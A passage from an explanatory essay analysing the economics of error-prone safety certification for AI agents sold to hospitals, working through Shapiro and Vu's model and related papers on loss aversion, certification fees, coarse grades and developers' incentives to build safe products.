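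The condition also depends on developers of unsafe agents not applying for certification. If they all applied too, the number of passes would equal the number of safe agents at every level of accuracy, so noise would not make a lone certificate more likely. A pass would also no longer prove that an agent was safe, and loss-averse hospitals would pay less for it. Under Shapiro and Vu's pricing rule, b would have to exceed 3 for noise to raise profits in the two-thirds example, though they do not give this calculation. The case for noisy certification therefore rests on false negatives and requires something to keep unsafe products out of the test.

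### Why accuracy wins without loss aversion

Shapiro and Vu's Proposition 4 covers buyers who care only about averages. For any number of quality levels, sellers earn less in every equilibrium with noisy certification than in the one with accurate certification, as long as the fee is low enough for some sellers to apply under accurate certification.

Blackwell's idea of scrambling, from the first section, helps explain why. When buyers care only about averages, the two sellers' joint profit before fees is the average distance between the buyers' estimates of the two products. A noisy certificate is a scrambled copy of an accurate one, and scrambling moves estimates towards the market average. The distance between two independent estimates therefore shrinks on average, even though some pairs that were equal now differ. In the example, the chance that only one seller is certified rises by 11%,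 but the price that seller can charge falls by 25%.

This argument assumes that the same developers apply whether certification is accurate or noisy. Shapiro and Vu show that accurate certification leads to the pattern of applications that gives sellers the highest total profit, so noise could not raise that profit by changing which developers apply.

The argument fails when buyers are loss-averse, because their willingness to pay is no longer an average. Scrambling still brings the estimates closer together, but it also creates doubt, which may reduce what buyers will pay for one product more than for the other.

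### More than two levels of safety

When products vary over several levels, Shapiro and Vu split a seller's profit into two parts. One comes from differences in expected quality, and Proposition 4 implies that noise always reduces it. The other is b times the differences in expected disappointment. If a little noise increases those differences, a large enough b makes noise profitable.

Proposition 5 gives sufficient conditions for a small amount of noise to raise profits. Each step up the quality scale must be at least as large as the one before it, and each level must contain more than twice as many products as all lower levels combined. The same sellers must apply, and publish the same results, with and without noise. Finally, b must be large enough.

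As in the two-level case, a product with the top grade is almost certainly excellent, so buyers discount it only slightly for uncertainty. A product with a lower grade or none carries a greater risk of falling short of what buyers expect of it, so they discount it more. The top-graded product's advantage therefore reflects both its higher expected quality and buyers' greater certainty about that quality.

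The requirement on how many products are in each grade is strict. With five safety grades, more than two thirds of all products would need to be in the top grade and fewer than one in 81 in the bottom one. Shapiro and Vu stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Their two-level example narrowly fails to meet them, because it has exactly twice as many safe developers as unsafe ones and the conditions require more than twice as many. The laboratory markets in the same paper, where every quality level was equally likely, are much further from meeting them.

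A market in which 10%, 22% and 68% of developers make agents worth $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, respectively, meets both requirements. If every developer above the lowest level applies, differentiating the two parts of profit shows that a little noise raises profit only when b is above about 1. So even in a market that Proposition 5 covers, the result may need buyers who are close to preferring an agent they know is dangerous to one they are unsure about.

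### Could ordinary caution do the same?

Risk-averse buyers also pay less for a doubtful agent, so they too weaken the blurring effect. Shapiro and Vu test this with a standard utility function in which a buyer's attitude to a gamble does not depend on wealth. In their example, noise is worthwhile only if the coefficient of risk aversion exceeds 0.797 per unit of value. They call such values unrealistic, citing the earlier illustration of a buyer who values an even chance of $5,000 or $10,000 at $5,000.87.

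That illustration assumes that one unit of value is one dollar. In the hospital example a unit is $1,000, so the same coefficient would make the gamble worth about $5,850, a cautious but not absurd valuation. The conclusion still holds, because a buyer with this utility function would refuse an even chance of losing $870 or winning any sum, however large, and it is hard to imagine a hospital doing that. The problem is worse for smaller purchases, since the coefficient needed is inversely proportional to the safety gap.

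### Who pays for the sellers' gain

Before fees, noise gains the sellers in the example about $19 each, or $37 together. Shapiro and Vu do not calculate the buyers' losses, but they are easy to work out because, under the pricing rule, a hospital's surplus always equals the value it places on the runner-up.

With accurate certification, that surplus averages $1,889, as calculated earlier. With α at 0.5 and b at 1, both agents have certificates 31% of the time, and the runner-up is then worth $3,000. Otherwise it is worth $1,125, so the average surplus falls to $1,704. Each hospital therefore loses $185 on average, five times the two sellers' combined gain. Hospitals would do better even with no certification, because they value an agent of unknown safety at $1,889 and would get it at a price of zero.

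The combined loss to hospitals and sellers is $148. Half of it is disappointment, which some readers may not count as a real cost. The other half arises because a hospital facing two uncertified agents can no longer tell when one of them is safe, and sometimes buys the unsafe one. The chance of buying an unsafe agent rises from 11.1% to 14.8%, which also affects the hospital's patients. If disappointment does not count, hospitals still lose $111, three times the sellers' gain.

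Certification errors can also help buyers. If hospitals have b = 0, noise raises their average surplus from $1,889 to $1,963 and leaves sellers worse off. Hospitals gain because an uncertified agent that might be safe is a better fallback than one that is certainly unsafe, and because the certified vendor has to lower its price. With α at 0.5 in this example, hospitals gain from noise only if b is below 0.29, and sellers gain only if b is above 0.80. Both lose when b is between those values.

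### Which errors a certifier would choose to avoid

Bottega and De Freitas (2019), in *Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly*, also study an error-prone certificate with two firms competing on price. In their model, buyers care about averages, not losses, and each firm knows the other's quality, whereas Shapiro and Vu's sellers know only their own.

*Imperfect Certification under Cournot Duopoly* (Grover and Bansal, 2015) describes an earlier version of Bottega and De Freitas's model, in which price equals production cost if both firms have a label or neither does. In both models, firms can charge more than cost when just one of them has the label.

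The two models differ on whether the test needs a fee to deter lower-quality sellers. In *Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly*, there can be an equilibrium in which only the better firm applies even if the test is free. The paper attributes this to strategic complementarity in prices, which means that a firm wants to raise its price when its rival does. A lower-quality firm may then prefer to stay visibly different from its rival, since copying it would start a price war. In Shapiro and Vu's model, an uncertified seller earns nothing when its rival has a certificate, so a free noisy test would also attract unsafe developers.

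*Imperfect certification in a Bertrand duopoly* finds that if the certifier cares about welfare and the test is cheap enough, the best test has a low rate of false negatives. In Shapiro and Vu's worked example, false negatives are the only errors, and the sellers' entire gain comes from them. A certifier acting for society would therefore try to remove the errors that sellers profit from. Still, Bottega and De Freitas find in *Imperfect Eco-labeling Signal in a Bertrand Duopoly*, the working paper behind the first article, that an error-prone environmental label raises welfare for all parameter values in their model.

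### A third seller, or a product not worth having

Shapiro and Vu's proofs cover only two sellers. Adding a third to the example, with b = 0 and everything else unchanged, overturns the finding that accurate certification is always more profitable without loss aversion. A seller now profits only if it has a certificate and both rivals lack one. This is rare under accurate certification, because two of the three agents are usually safe, so average profit is only $148. Average profit rises to $165 when α is 0.5.

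If N vendors compete and only the safe ones apply, a small amount of noise raises profits when q(N − 1 + b) is greater than 1. Adding a vendor therefore has the same effect on this condition as adding 1 to b. With three vendors, if more than half of developers are safe, vendors gain from a little noise even when buyers have no loss aversion. This calculation extends Shapiro and Vu's pricing rule and is not one of their results. It matters for AI products because a hospital would often have more than two vendors to choose from.

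Karle and Peitz give another reason not to generalise from two firms. In their model, firms are located around a circle and compete only with their neighbours. They find that more firms lead to higher prices when consumers are loss-averse, in a setting where the number of firms would not affect competition without loss aversion. The model doesn't include certification, so it doesn't confirm the calculation above, but it is another case where adding sellers does not have the usual effect.

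Shapiro and Vu also assume that every buyer buys something. This does not affect the result in the example, where even an unsafe agent is worth $1,000 and the runner-up is free, but it is a strong assumption for a product that can do serious harm. Suppose again that an unsafe agent is worth minus $3,000 to the hospital. Nobody would then take an uncertified agent, even for free, whether α is 1 or 0.5. A vendor with the only certificate therefore faces no competition and can charge the full $3,000. Noise no longer lowers that price, so the blurring effect disappears and only the differentiation effect remains.

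The table gives average profits per seller before fees and average surplus per hospital under these different assumptions. Here q is 2/3, noisy certification has an α of 0.5, and only safe developers apply.

| Market | b | Seller's profit, accurate | Seller's profit, noisy | Hospital's surplus, accurate | Hospital's surplus, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vendors | 0 | $444 | $370 | $1,889 | $1,963 |
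| Two vendors | 1 | $444 | $463 | $1,889 | $1,704 |
| Three vendors | 0 | $148 | $165 | $2,481 | $2,374 |
| Three vendors | 1 | $148 | $206 | $2,481 | $2,218 |
| Two vendors, harmful unsafe agent | 0 or 1 | $667 | $741 | $1,333 | $926 |

So loss aversion is only one of several things that can make false negatives profitable. Sellers gain in every row except the first, and whenever they gain, hospitals lose more than the sellers gain together.

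The effect of certification errors also depends on how sellers compete. Grover and Bansal replace price competition with Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market then determines the price. They also let buyers differ and allow some to buy nothing. Firms in such a market can make money even when buyers cannot tell their products apart, so they gain less from looking different. Grover and Bansal find that under full information, a bigger quality difference raises the better firm's revenue but lowers the other's, whereas under price competition it would benefit both. Noise that makes two similar products look different may therefore not benefit both sellers in a Cournot market.

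### Different buyers, costs and unknown error rates

The assumption of identical buyers favours noisy certification. Suppose that, in the market with two vendors and α = 0.5, some hospitals are loss-averse (b = 1) and others are not (b = 0). The loss-averse hospitals will pay up to $1,875 extra for the certified agent, and the others up to $1,500. The certified agent's vendor can charge $1,500 and serve everyone, or charge $1,875 and serve only the loss-averse hospitals. If at least a fifth of hospitals have b = 0, the higher price earns no more than the lower one. The vendor then charges $1,500, and average profit is $370, the same as if no hospital were loss-averse.

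A fifth is a small share compared with the half or so of the American public that Chapman and colleagues classified as loss-tolerant, and such buyers would pay even less extra for certainty. Shapiro and Vu name differences in loss aversion as a subject for future research. Other differences between buyers can have the opposite effect. In a second model by Karle and Peitz, some consumers know everything from the start and others do not. If the two firms in that market differ enough, a larger share of informed consumers makes it less competitive.

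The assumption of zero production cost is less troublesome. A cost below $1,000 that is the same for every agent raises both vendors' prices by that amount and does not change their profits. The assumption becomes a problem if safe agents cost more to run, for instance because a second AI system has to check their answers. A safe vendor that failed certification could not then charge as little as an unsafe one, and hospitals might treat a very low price as a sign that an agent is unsafe. Hospitals could then learn from prices some of what certification had missed, making a missing certificate less ambiguous.

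When the model compares profits, it also holds fixed which developers apply for certification, although loss aversion may change that too. Zhang and Li (2021), in *Quality Disclosure Under Consumer Loss Aversion*, point out that firms can disclose information to reduce consumers' uncertainty about quality and the resulting sense of loss, so sellers facing loss-averse buyers may have an extra reason to apply. The certification errors must also be independent across the two sellers. If a certifier failed both safe agents for the same reason, they would be tied, a possibility that a later section considers for AI audits.

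The model assumes that hospitals know α, which they need to work out that an uncertified agent has a 25% chance of being safe. If they wrongly believed that certification was accurate, they would treat every uncertified agent as unsafe and pay $2,000 extra for a certified one, however many safe agents the certifier had failed. With a true α of 0.5, each seller's average profit would then be $494, which is higher than in the worked example and would not depend on loss aversion.

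## Who applies for a certificate

Sellers in the two-vendor example profit from certification errors only if developers of unsafe agents don't apply. These developers have no reason to take an accurate test, but they may take a noisy one in the hope of a false positive if the fee is low enough.

### The price of a gamble

If α is still 0.5, q is 2/3 and b is 1, and hospitals expect only safe developers to apply, they will be certain that any certified agent is safe. An unsafe agent would pass the test with probability 1/3. Its developer would then earn $1,875 if the rival had no certificate, which happens with probability 4/9, and nothing otherwise. Before the fee, applying is therefore worth 1/3 × 4/9 × $1,875, or $278, to an unsafe developer. A safe agent passes with probability 5/6, so applying is worth $694 to its developer. At a fee between $278 and $694, only safe developers apply.

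Proposition A1, in the appendix to Shapiro and Vu's paper, gives the bounds in general. Only safe developers apply for noisy certification if

(1 − α)q × K < c/(Δ(1 − q)) ≤ (α + (1 − α)q) × K

Here K is 1 + b × (chance that an uncertified agent is safe), the same factor as in the rule for profits. On the left, K is multiplied by an unsafe agent's chance of passing, and on the right by a safe agent's chance. As accuracy falls, these two chances get closer and the range of suitable fees shrinks. Under accurate certification, any fee up to $667 is suitable.

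The last column of this table comes from those bounds. The middle column, which Shapiro and Vu do not calculate, gives the highest fee at which every developer applies.

| Accuracy | Every developer applies up to | Only safe developers apply between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $41 | $47 and $685 |
| 0.8 | $76 | $99 and $695 |
| 0.5 | $130 | $278 and $694 |
| 0.25 | $104 | $444 and $667 |

Shapiro and Vu state that fees from $444 to $667 keep unsafe developers out at every level of accuracy. Their bounds support this for the whole range only if α is above 0.25. This mistake doesn't undermine their example, because noise doesn't raise profits when α is below 0.25.

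These amounts are for one hospital. A vendor competing to supply 1,000 similar hospitals would find the gamble worth taking at any fee below $278,000. A fixed fee that deters a small developer may therefore not deter a large one, which is a problem when AI products sell to thousands of organisations at once.

Retesting would make it even more attractive to apply with an unsafe agent. The model allows each developer one application, but a developer who could take the test twice and hide a first failure would pass an unsafe agent with probability 5/9 rather than 1/3, if the errors were independent. The fee deters only developers who know that their agent is unsafe. A developer who can't tell has the same reason to apply as anyone else.

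### When every developer applies

When α = 0.5 and the fee is below $130, both kinds of developer apply and publish only passing results. An agent with a certificate then has a 5/6 chance of being safe, and one without has a 1/3 chance. Hospitals would pay $2,389 for a certified agent and $1,222 for an uncertified one, a difference of $1,167 instead of $1,875. Average profit before fees falls from $463 to $259.

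At fees between $130 and $278, only some unsafe developers apply in the stable outcome. At $193, for example, half of them do. If hospitals expected no unsafe developers to apply, a certificate would be valuable enough that they would apply, but if all of them applied, it would no longer be worth the fee.

Working out each seller's average profit after fees shows how much depends on this.

| Fee | Who applies when α = 0.5 | Profit, accurate | Profit, α = 0.5 |
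|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Everyone | $378 | $159 |
| $193 | Safe developers and half of the unsafe ones | $316 | $193 |
| $300 | Safe developers | $244 | $263 |
| $500 | Safe developers | $111 | $130 |
| $680 | Safe developers | $0 | $10 |

At a fee of $680, no developer applies for accurate certification, because a safe developer would gain only $667 from it. Developers still apply for noisy certification at that fee, though they earn almost nothing from it.

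Noise therefore raises sellers' profits only if certification costs roughly $270 or more. Even this comparison favors noisy certification, because it uses the same fee for both tests. The noisy test leaves each seller with $278 at its best fee, which is just high enough to keep unsafe developers out. An accurate test leaves them with more whenever it costs less than $250. Sellers who could choose both the price and the accuracy of their certificates would therefore want cheap, accurate ones.

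### A seller with no rival

Two sellers competing on price are better off with any certificate that some sellers buy than with none. A single seller may not be, because its profit depends on how much buyers are willing to pay. If buyers care only about averages, certification raises the price of a safe agent and lowers the price of an unsafe one, and these changes cancel out on average, so the seller just loses the fee.

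Huh and colleagues compare three arrangements for a single seller: no certification, accurate certification, and noisy certification that is accurate half the time. They find that noisy certification is never the most profitable and can be the least profitable. But it can be more profitable than accurate certification because it discourages sellers from certifying too much.

The hospital figures, which are not from their paper, can illustrate both findings. The table shows a lone vendor's average profit after fees when b is 1.

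| Fee | No certification | Accurate | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,889 | $2,133 | $1,700 |
| $1,800 | $1,889 | $1,133 | $1,889 |

At the low fee, accurate certification is worth buying because it removes the doubt that makes loss-averse hospitals pay less. The noisy test attracts both safe and unsafe vendors and leaves much of that doubt, so the vendor would be better off without the test. *The Quality of Certification and Its Effect on Market Outcomes*, an earlier working paper by Shapiro, Huh and Ham, similarly finds that certification benefits sellers only when it is sufficiently accurate.

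At the high fee of $1,800, accurate certification can leave a safe vendor worse off than no certification. If hospitals expect every safe vendor to obtain an accurate certificate, they treat an agent without one as unsafe and pay only $1,000 for it. A safe vendor then does better to buy the certificate and sell for $3,000, which leaves $1,200 after the fee, but it could have charged $1,889 if certification did not exist. With the noisy test, applying would raise a safe vendor's revenue by at most $1,563 on average. That is less than the fee, so nobody applies and hospitals have no reason to think badly of an uncertified agent. Noise helps here by making the certificate not worth buying, so this result is not an argument for noisy certification.

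In this single-seller setting, experiments supported noisy certification even less than the theory did, as a later section describes. But noise did discourage applications in Shapiro and Vu's laboratory markets with two sellers. When product qualities were close together, sellers applied for accurate certification 56% of the time and for noisy certification 27%.

### Why loss aversion encourages disclosure

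Loss aversion can change who applies even when certification is always accurate. Zhang and Li find that when disclosure is accurate, similar competing firms disclose their quality more often if consumers are loss-averse.

The two-type example can't show this, because with accurate certification a missing certificate proves that an agent is unsafe, so hospitals have no uncertainty to dislike. Suppose instead that each of two vendors has an agent equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $1,000, and that disclosing an accurate result costs $125. If hospitals care only about average value, a vendor discloses when its agent is worth more than $500. A vendor whose agent is worth exactly $500 faces a rival that doesn't disclose half the time, and hospitals then value the rival's agent at $250. Disclosing therefore gains the vendor $250 half the time, or $125 on average, which equals the cost.

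A silent vendor's agent could be worth anything from nothing up to the threshold at which vendors start to disclose. Hospitals with b = 1 dislike that uncertainty and pay less for the agent. Silence becomes less attractive relative to disclosure, so the threshold falls to $447 and the share of vendors who disclose rises from 50% to 55%.

This example uses Shapiro and Vu's pricing rule, not Zhang and Li's model, but it gives similar results for profits and buyers. Loss aversion raises each vendor's average profit after disclosure costs from $83 to $96, because silent vendors are weaker competitors, and lowers the hospital's average surplus from $354 to $309. Zhang and Li likewise find that loss aversion benefits both competitors but reduces consumer surplus and social welfare. Loss aversion hurts a monopolist, which has no rival for hospitals to value less.

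Even when information is accurate, their result covers only firms that decide at the same time whether to disclose. When one firm discloses before the other, loss aversion can discourage the second from disclosing.

Loss aversion can also discourage the disclosure of good news. *Strategic Disclosure and Investor Loss Aversion* (Huang, Piotroski and Xie, 2025) studies managers who may or may not have news about their firm's earnings. These managers volunteer mildly bad news and withhold mildly good news so that loss-averse investors don't form expectations that the firm then misses. The same motive could affect an AI developer whose hospital customers would discover its agent's faults only gradually. A moderately good certificate might raise the hospitals' expectations more than the developer would like.

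### Why certifiers may prefer vague results

Shapiro and Vu treat the fee and the level of accuracy as given, and leave the certifier's choices to future research. A certifier with no competitors would presumably charge the most that safe developers would pay. In the two-vendor example, that is $667 for an accurate test and $694 at α = 0.5, with a maximum of about $700 at an accuracy of about 0.66. The certifier would then collect the whole gain from noise, even where errors make certificates more valuable to sellers.

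According to a much older argument, certifiers gain from telling buyers little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that when sellers choose their quality, a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals.

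A certificate that carries almost no information is valuable because buyers draw conclusions about sellers who lack it. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a buyer learns something when a seller declines to pay for an inspection, but learns nothing when a buyer-paid inspection does not take place. Suppose a certifier sells a seal to any vendor who pays, whatever the quality of its agent, and hospitals treat a vendor without the seal as unsafe. With b at 0, a lone vendor gets $2,333 with the seal and $1,000 without it. The certifier can therefore charge up to $1,333 for a seal that gives hospitals no information.

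This scheme would not work the same way if two vendors competed on price. If both always bought the seal, neither could recover the fee, so a certifier serving competing sellers has to create some difference between them. Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

The seller in Lizzeri's model knows its own quality, but an AI developer may have only a rough idea of how often its agent gives dangerous advice. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) is therefore more relevant, because its sellers are also unsure of their quality. Its single certifier can learn both from testing the product and from which of several contracts the seller chooses. The certifier might offer the same uninformative test at a range of prices, so that buyers can infer how confident a seller is from the price it pays. In the paper's main example, a seller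 who believes it has a 50% chance of being high quality pays 25% of the top price, and one who believes the chance is 80% pays 64%.

The certifier in their model always gets sellers to reveal everything they know, because it can keep all of the value this creates. Informative tests are less profitable for it. If it offers a doubtful seller a more informative test, a confident seller also wants that contract, because a confident seller is more likely to get a good result. The certifier then has to leave the confident seller more money to stop it from choosing the doubtful seller's contract. The certifier therefore restricts testing, and in the main example it provides no test information. This would be a serious failing in a safety certificate, because buyers would learn how confident developers were but not whether that confidence was justified.

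### Coarse grades that attract more applicants

A certifier that doesn't seek profit may also have reason to withhold detail. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) consider a certifier that measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform the public. Applying is voluntary and costs the seller something, so the certifier has to consider which sellers will apply.

In the paper's simplest example, quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With exact grades and an application cost of 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply, because a middling grade is too small an improvement over staying silent. A pass mark of 0.5 attracts half of all sellers, because those who barely pass get the same grade as the best. The public's average squared error in estimating quality falls from 0.043 to 0.021. An "honors" scheme, which gives exact scores above 0.8 and a plain pass between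 0.4 and 0.8, attracts 60% of sellers and cuts the error to 0.011. Pass/fail beats exact grading in this example only when the application cost is above about 0.31, but some form of coarse grading is always better than exact grading.

Real labels fit the pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All 5 mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. They did not analyse the difference formally, and they note that governments may be more likely to require labels where quality is easy to measure.

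Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, reach a similar conclusion for sellers who do not know their own quality before the test and who give up more by selling a better good. A profit-maximising certifier then offers a test that sellers value highly and charges so much that only some of them take it. Sellers with bad results can conceal them and look the same as sellers who were never tested. A regulator who wanted buyers to know more could require a less precise test that groups the worst results together. The fee would fall, every seller would take the test, and all of the results would be disclosed. Asseyer and Weksler cite US municipal bonds, about half of which are rated, on a scale of around 20 steps, and the Energy Star label, which has three possible grades and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market.

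Neither paper supports random errors. Harbaugh and Rasmusen require the certifier to give equally good products the same grade, and the regulator's scheme in Asseyer and Weksler makes bad products harder to tell apart without mixing them up with good ones. A certifier who wants more AI developers to apply could follow the papers' advice by publishing a simple pass or a few broad grades, while making the examination as accurate as possible.

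### Expensive, unreliable and widely bought

Random errors can also attract applicants, according to *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026). In its model, a firm knows its own value and can pay to have a report published. Investors, who are not loss-averse, see the report with random noise. The firm cares about its expected market price, so it is more like the lone vendor than like one of two vendors cutting prices.

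Without noise, some firms stay silent whenever reporting costs anything, because the weakest firm that reports is priced at exactly its true value. With noise, investors can't easily tell that firm from better ones, so reporting raises its price above its true value, while staying silent marks it as one of the worst. Every firm therefore reports if the cost is low enough, for example when the cost and the typical size of the noise both equal one standard deviation of firms' values.

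At higher costs there are two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what investors expect. In one, few firms report, and their number falls as the cost rises and grows with more noise. In the other, most firms report because investors are very suspicious of firms that don't. There, a higher cost goes with even more reporting, while more noise reduces it. This is the trap of the $1,800 certificate across a whole market.

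Bertomeu and colleagues then let a single certifier set the cost as a fee. They conservatively assume the outcome that earns the certifier least. Still, once the noise exceeds about 0.37 standard deviations of firms' values, the certifier charges a high fee and most firms pay it. Its profit rises with the noise, up to a ceiling of about 1.6 standard deviations per firm. They suggest this explains why companies widely buy environmental, social and governance ratings despite complaints that the ratings are costly and unreliable. They also warn that rules to improve the quality of ratings may lead fewer firms to volunteer for them.

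AI developers may pay for an unreliable safety certificate because buyers would think worse of them without it. The number of developers who pay for a certificate is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.

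## Whether certification errors give developers more reason to make products safe

Even if developers buy an unreliable certificate mainly to avoid suspicion, it could do some good by leading more of them to build safe products. Shapiro and Vu's model takes quality as given, so it can't show whether this happens. That depends on how much more developers earn from a safe product than from an unsafe one, not on their overall profits.

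A small extension of the model, not in Shapiro and Vu's paper, answers this question. Each developer first decides whether to pay to make its agent safe. Hospitals can't see that decision, but they correctly anticipate q, the share of developers who pay. Certification, disclosure and pricing then work as before.

### When only safe developers apply

If the certification fee deters unsafe developers from applying, they never hold a certificate and earn nothing. The return to safety, before subtracting the fee, is then what a safe developer earns. Under accurate certification, a safe developer earns the whole safety gap, Δ, when its rival is unsafe and nothing otherwise, so the return is Δ(1 − q), or $667 in the two-thirds example.

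Noise multiplies the return by the same two factors as it does profits, a safe agent's chance of passing and an increase due to loss aversion. The return becomes

Δ(1 − q) × (α + (1 − α)q) × [1 + bq(1 − α)/(1 + q(1 − α))]

With b = 1 and α = 0.5, the return is $667 × 5/6 × 1.25, or $694, about 4% more than with an accurate test. Without loss aversion, it would be $556.

A seller's average profit before fees is q times this return, so the two rise or fall together as long as q stays the same. Shapiro and Vu's condition for higher profits is then also the condition for a higher return. The strictness of that condition depends on how many developers are safe to begin with.

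| Share of safe developers | Return, accurate | Return, α = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $1,333 | $1,016 | −24% |
| 1/2 | $1,000 | $900 | −10% |
| 2/3 | $667 | $694 | +4% |
| 0.8 | $400 | $463 | +16% |
| 0.9 | $200 | $249 | +24% |

The earlier threshold for b implies that certification errors, however small, can raise the return only if q, the share of developers who are already safe, is above 1/(1 + b). When b is 1, that share must be more than half, and at α = 0.5 it must be above 62%. Where safe developers are rare, hospitals expect little of an uncertified agent and so have little risk of disappointment, which means loss aversion can't make up for the certificates that safe developers lose.

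Lower estimates of loss aversion raise the threshold. At least 59% of developers would have to be safe if loss aversion is 0.69 (the lower of the two conversions of the median estimate described earlier), and at least 76% if it is 0.31 (the figure from the reanalysed lotteries).

So certification errors strengthen the incentive to make products safe when most developers already do, and weaken it when few do. With nine safe developers in ten, errors add $49 to the return to safety, but with one in three they reduce it by $317. This weakens the case for using a noisy certificate to get a new industry to take safety seriously. Without any certificate, though, the return to safety is zero, so even a noisy one gives developers a much stronger incentive.

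### How large the return ought to be

A higher return on safety isn't always an improvement. When a developer makes its agent safe, a hospital gains $2,000 of value if the rival's agent is unsafe. If the rival's agent is safe, the hospital gains nothing, because it could have bought that one instead. The expected gain is $667, which equals the developer's return under accurate certification. A larger return would lead developers to spend more on safety than hospitals gain from it.

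Society might still want developers to have more reason to make products safe, for two reasons. Patients may suffer losses that don't affect what a hospital will pay, in which case $667 is too little. The certification fee also reduces the developer's return. At the $500 fee in Shapiro and Vu's illustration, a safe developer keeps only $167 under accurate certification and $194 at α = 0.5. But cutting the fee for an accurate certificate by $28 would raise the return just as much, without failing any safe agents.

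### When unsafe developers apply too

All this depends on unsafe developers not applying for certification. As the previous section showed, every developer applies when the fee is $100 and α is 0.5. Under accurate certification, only safe developers pay the fee, and their return from being safe is $567 after paying it. Under noisy certification, both kinds of developer pay, so the fee doesn't affect the return from being safe. A pass is worth $389 on average, which is the $1,167 price advantage multiplied by the one-in-three chance that the rival has no certificate. A safe developer passes five times in six and an unsafe one two times in six, so being safe raises the chance of passing by only 50 percentage points. The return is therefore $194, about a third of the return under accurate certification. At a fee of $193, when half of the unsafe developers apply, the return after the fee is $290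 with noise and $474 without.

For any accuracy, the return before fees when everyone applies is

Δ(1 − q) × α² × [1 + b(1 − α)(2q − 1)]

Certification errors make a certificate less valuable and make getting one depend less on whether the agent is safe. Only the first effect lowers average profits, because a certificate that goes to the wrong developer still earns that developer money. In the two-thirds example, slight noise raises average profits once b is above 3, but it raises the return on building safe agents only once b is above 6. Between those values, noise increases profits but gives developers less reason to build safe agents. Both thresholds are far above any plausible degree of loss aversion.

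### Whether hospitals buy fewer unsafe agents

From a patient's point of view, the return to safety matters only if it changes which agents hospitals use. When only safe developers apply, a hospital buys an unsafe agent if neither vendor has a certificate and the agent it picks happens to be unsafe. The probability of this is

(1 − q)² × (1 + q(1 − α))

If investment doesn't change, noise produces the rise from 11.1% to 14.8% already found for the two-thirds example.

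The higher return should lead more developers to make their agents safe. Suppose that the fee is $500 and that the cost of making an agent safe is spread evenly across developers, from nothing to $250 per hospital. Under accurate certification, safety pays for the two thirds of developers whose cost is below $167. Noise initially raises the return after the fee to $194. As more developers invest, however, each safe vendor is more likely to face a safe rival, and the return falls. It settles at $171, with 68.2% of developers making safe agents. Hospitals then buy an unsafe agent 13.5% of the time, which is still more often than with an accurate test.

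Investment responds most strongly if all developers have the same cost, because a slight increase in the return then leads more of them to invest until competition removes the increase. Even then, only 68.5% of developers end up safe, and unsafe agents make up 13.3% of purchases.

The next table repeats the calculation for other markets, with b = 1 and a fee that keeps unsafe developers out. The first column gives the share of safe developers under accurate certification, and the other columns give the share of purchases that are unsafe.

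| Share of safe developers at first | Accurate | α = 0.5, same investment | α = 0.5, strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44.4% | 51.9% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 25.0% | 31.3% | 47.5% |
| 2/3 | 11.1% | 14.8% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

In the first two rows, noise lowers the return, so the strongest response is for developers to stop investing. If one developer in three is safe at first and all have the same costs, safety and certification together must cost $1,333. At α = 0.5, the return never exceeds about $1,050, whatever share of developers is safe, so nobody invests. Real developers have different costs and would not all stop investing at once. But certification errors can do much more harm in a market where few products are safe than good in a market where most are.

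For errors close to zero, algebra gives a simple test. At a given level of investment, unsafe purchases rise by a proportion q(1 − α). The strongest possible response reduces them by 2(q(b + 1) − 1)(1 − α). The second effect is larger only if

q(2b + 1) > 2

When b is 1, a market passes the test only if more than two thirds of developers are already safe, so the running example lies exactly on the boundary. The threshold is 84% when b is 0.69, and no market passes when b is 0.5 or less.

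Passing this test is not enough, because developers must also respond strongly to higher returns. If 80% of developers are safe and b is 1, every additional $10 of return would have to persuade at least another 1% of all developers to make their agents safe. Meeting these conditions reduces unsafe purchases only slightly. With α at 0.9 and the strongest possible response, they fall from 4.0% to 3.9% in that market.

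If an unsafe agent is instead worth minus $3,000 to a hospital, hospitals refuse uncertified agents even at a price of zero. In the two-thirds example, noise then raises the return from $1,000 to $1,111, whether or not hospitals are loss-averse. This gives developers more reason to invest in safety, but noise doesn't protect patients from unsafe agents any better than an accurate test, because no hospital buys an unsafe agent under either test. Noise also raises the share of hospitals without any agent from 11% to 20%, or to 15% if investment responds as strongly as possible.

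### Pass marks and random disclosure

Several papers on rating design find reasons for a certifier to publish less than it knows, even when buyers care only about averages. In these papers, sellers choose their quality, and the certifier often wants that quality to be as high as possible.

A pass mark can lead a developer to make its product safer than it would if buyers saw the exact safety score. Suppose that hospitals pay whatever they believe an agent's safety is worth, and that providing safety worth s thousand dollars costs a developer s²/2 thousand. If hospitals see the exact level, the developer stops at $1,000 of safety, because each further dollar of safety would cost more than a dollar, and it makes a profit of $500. If hospitals see only whether the agent reaches $1,900 and pay nothing for one that fails, the developer does best by spending $1,805 to reach the mark. Its profit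 is then only $95, but it would earn nothing if it provided less safety.

A high pass mark also discourages developers with higher costs from trying to pass. A developer with twice the costs would provide $500 of safety under exact scores and would not try to reach a pass mark above $1,000. If the market has equal numbers of both kinds of developer, they provide $750 of safety on average under exact scores, but each provides $1,000 under a pass mark of $1,000.

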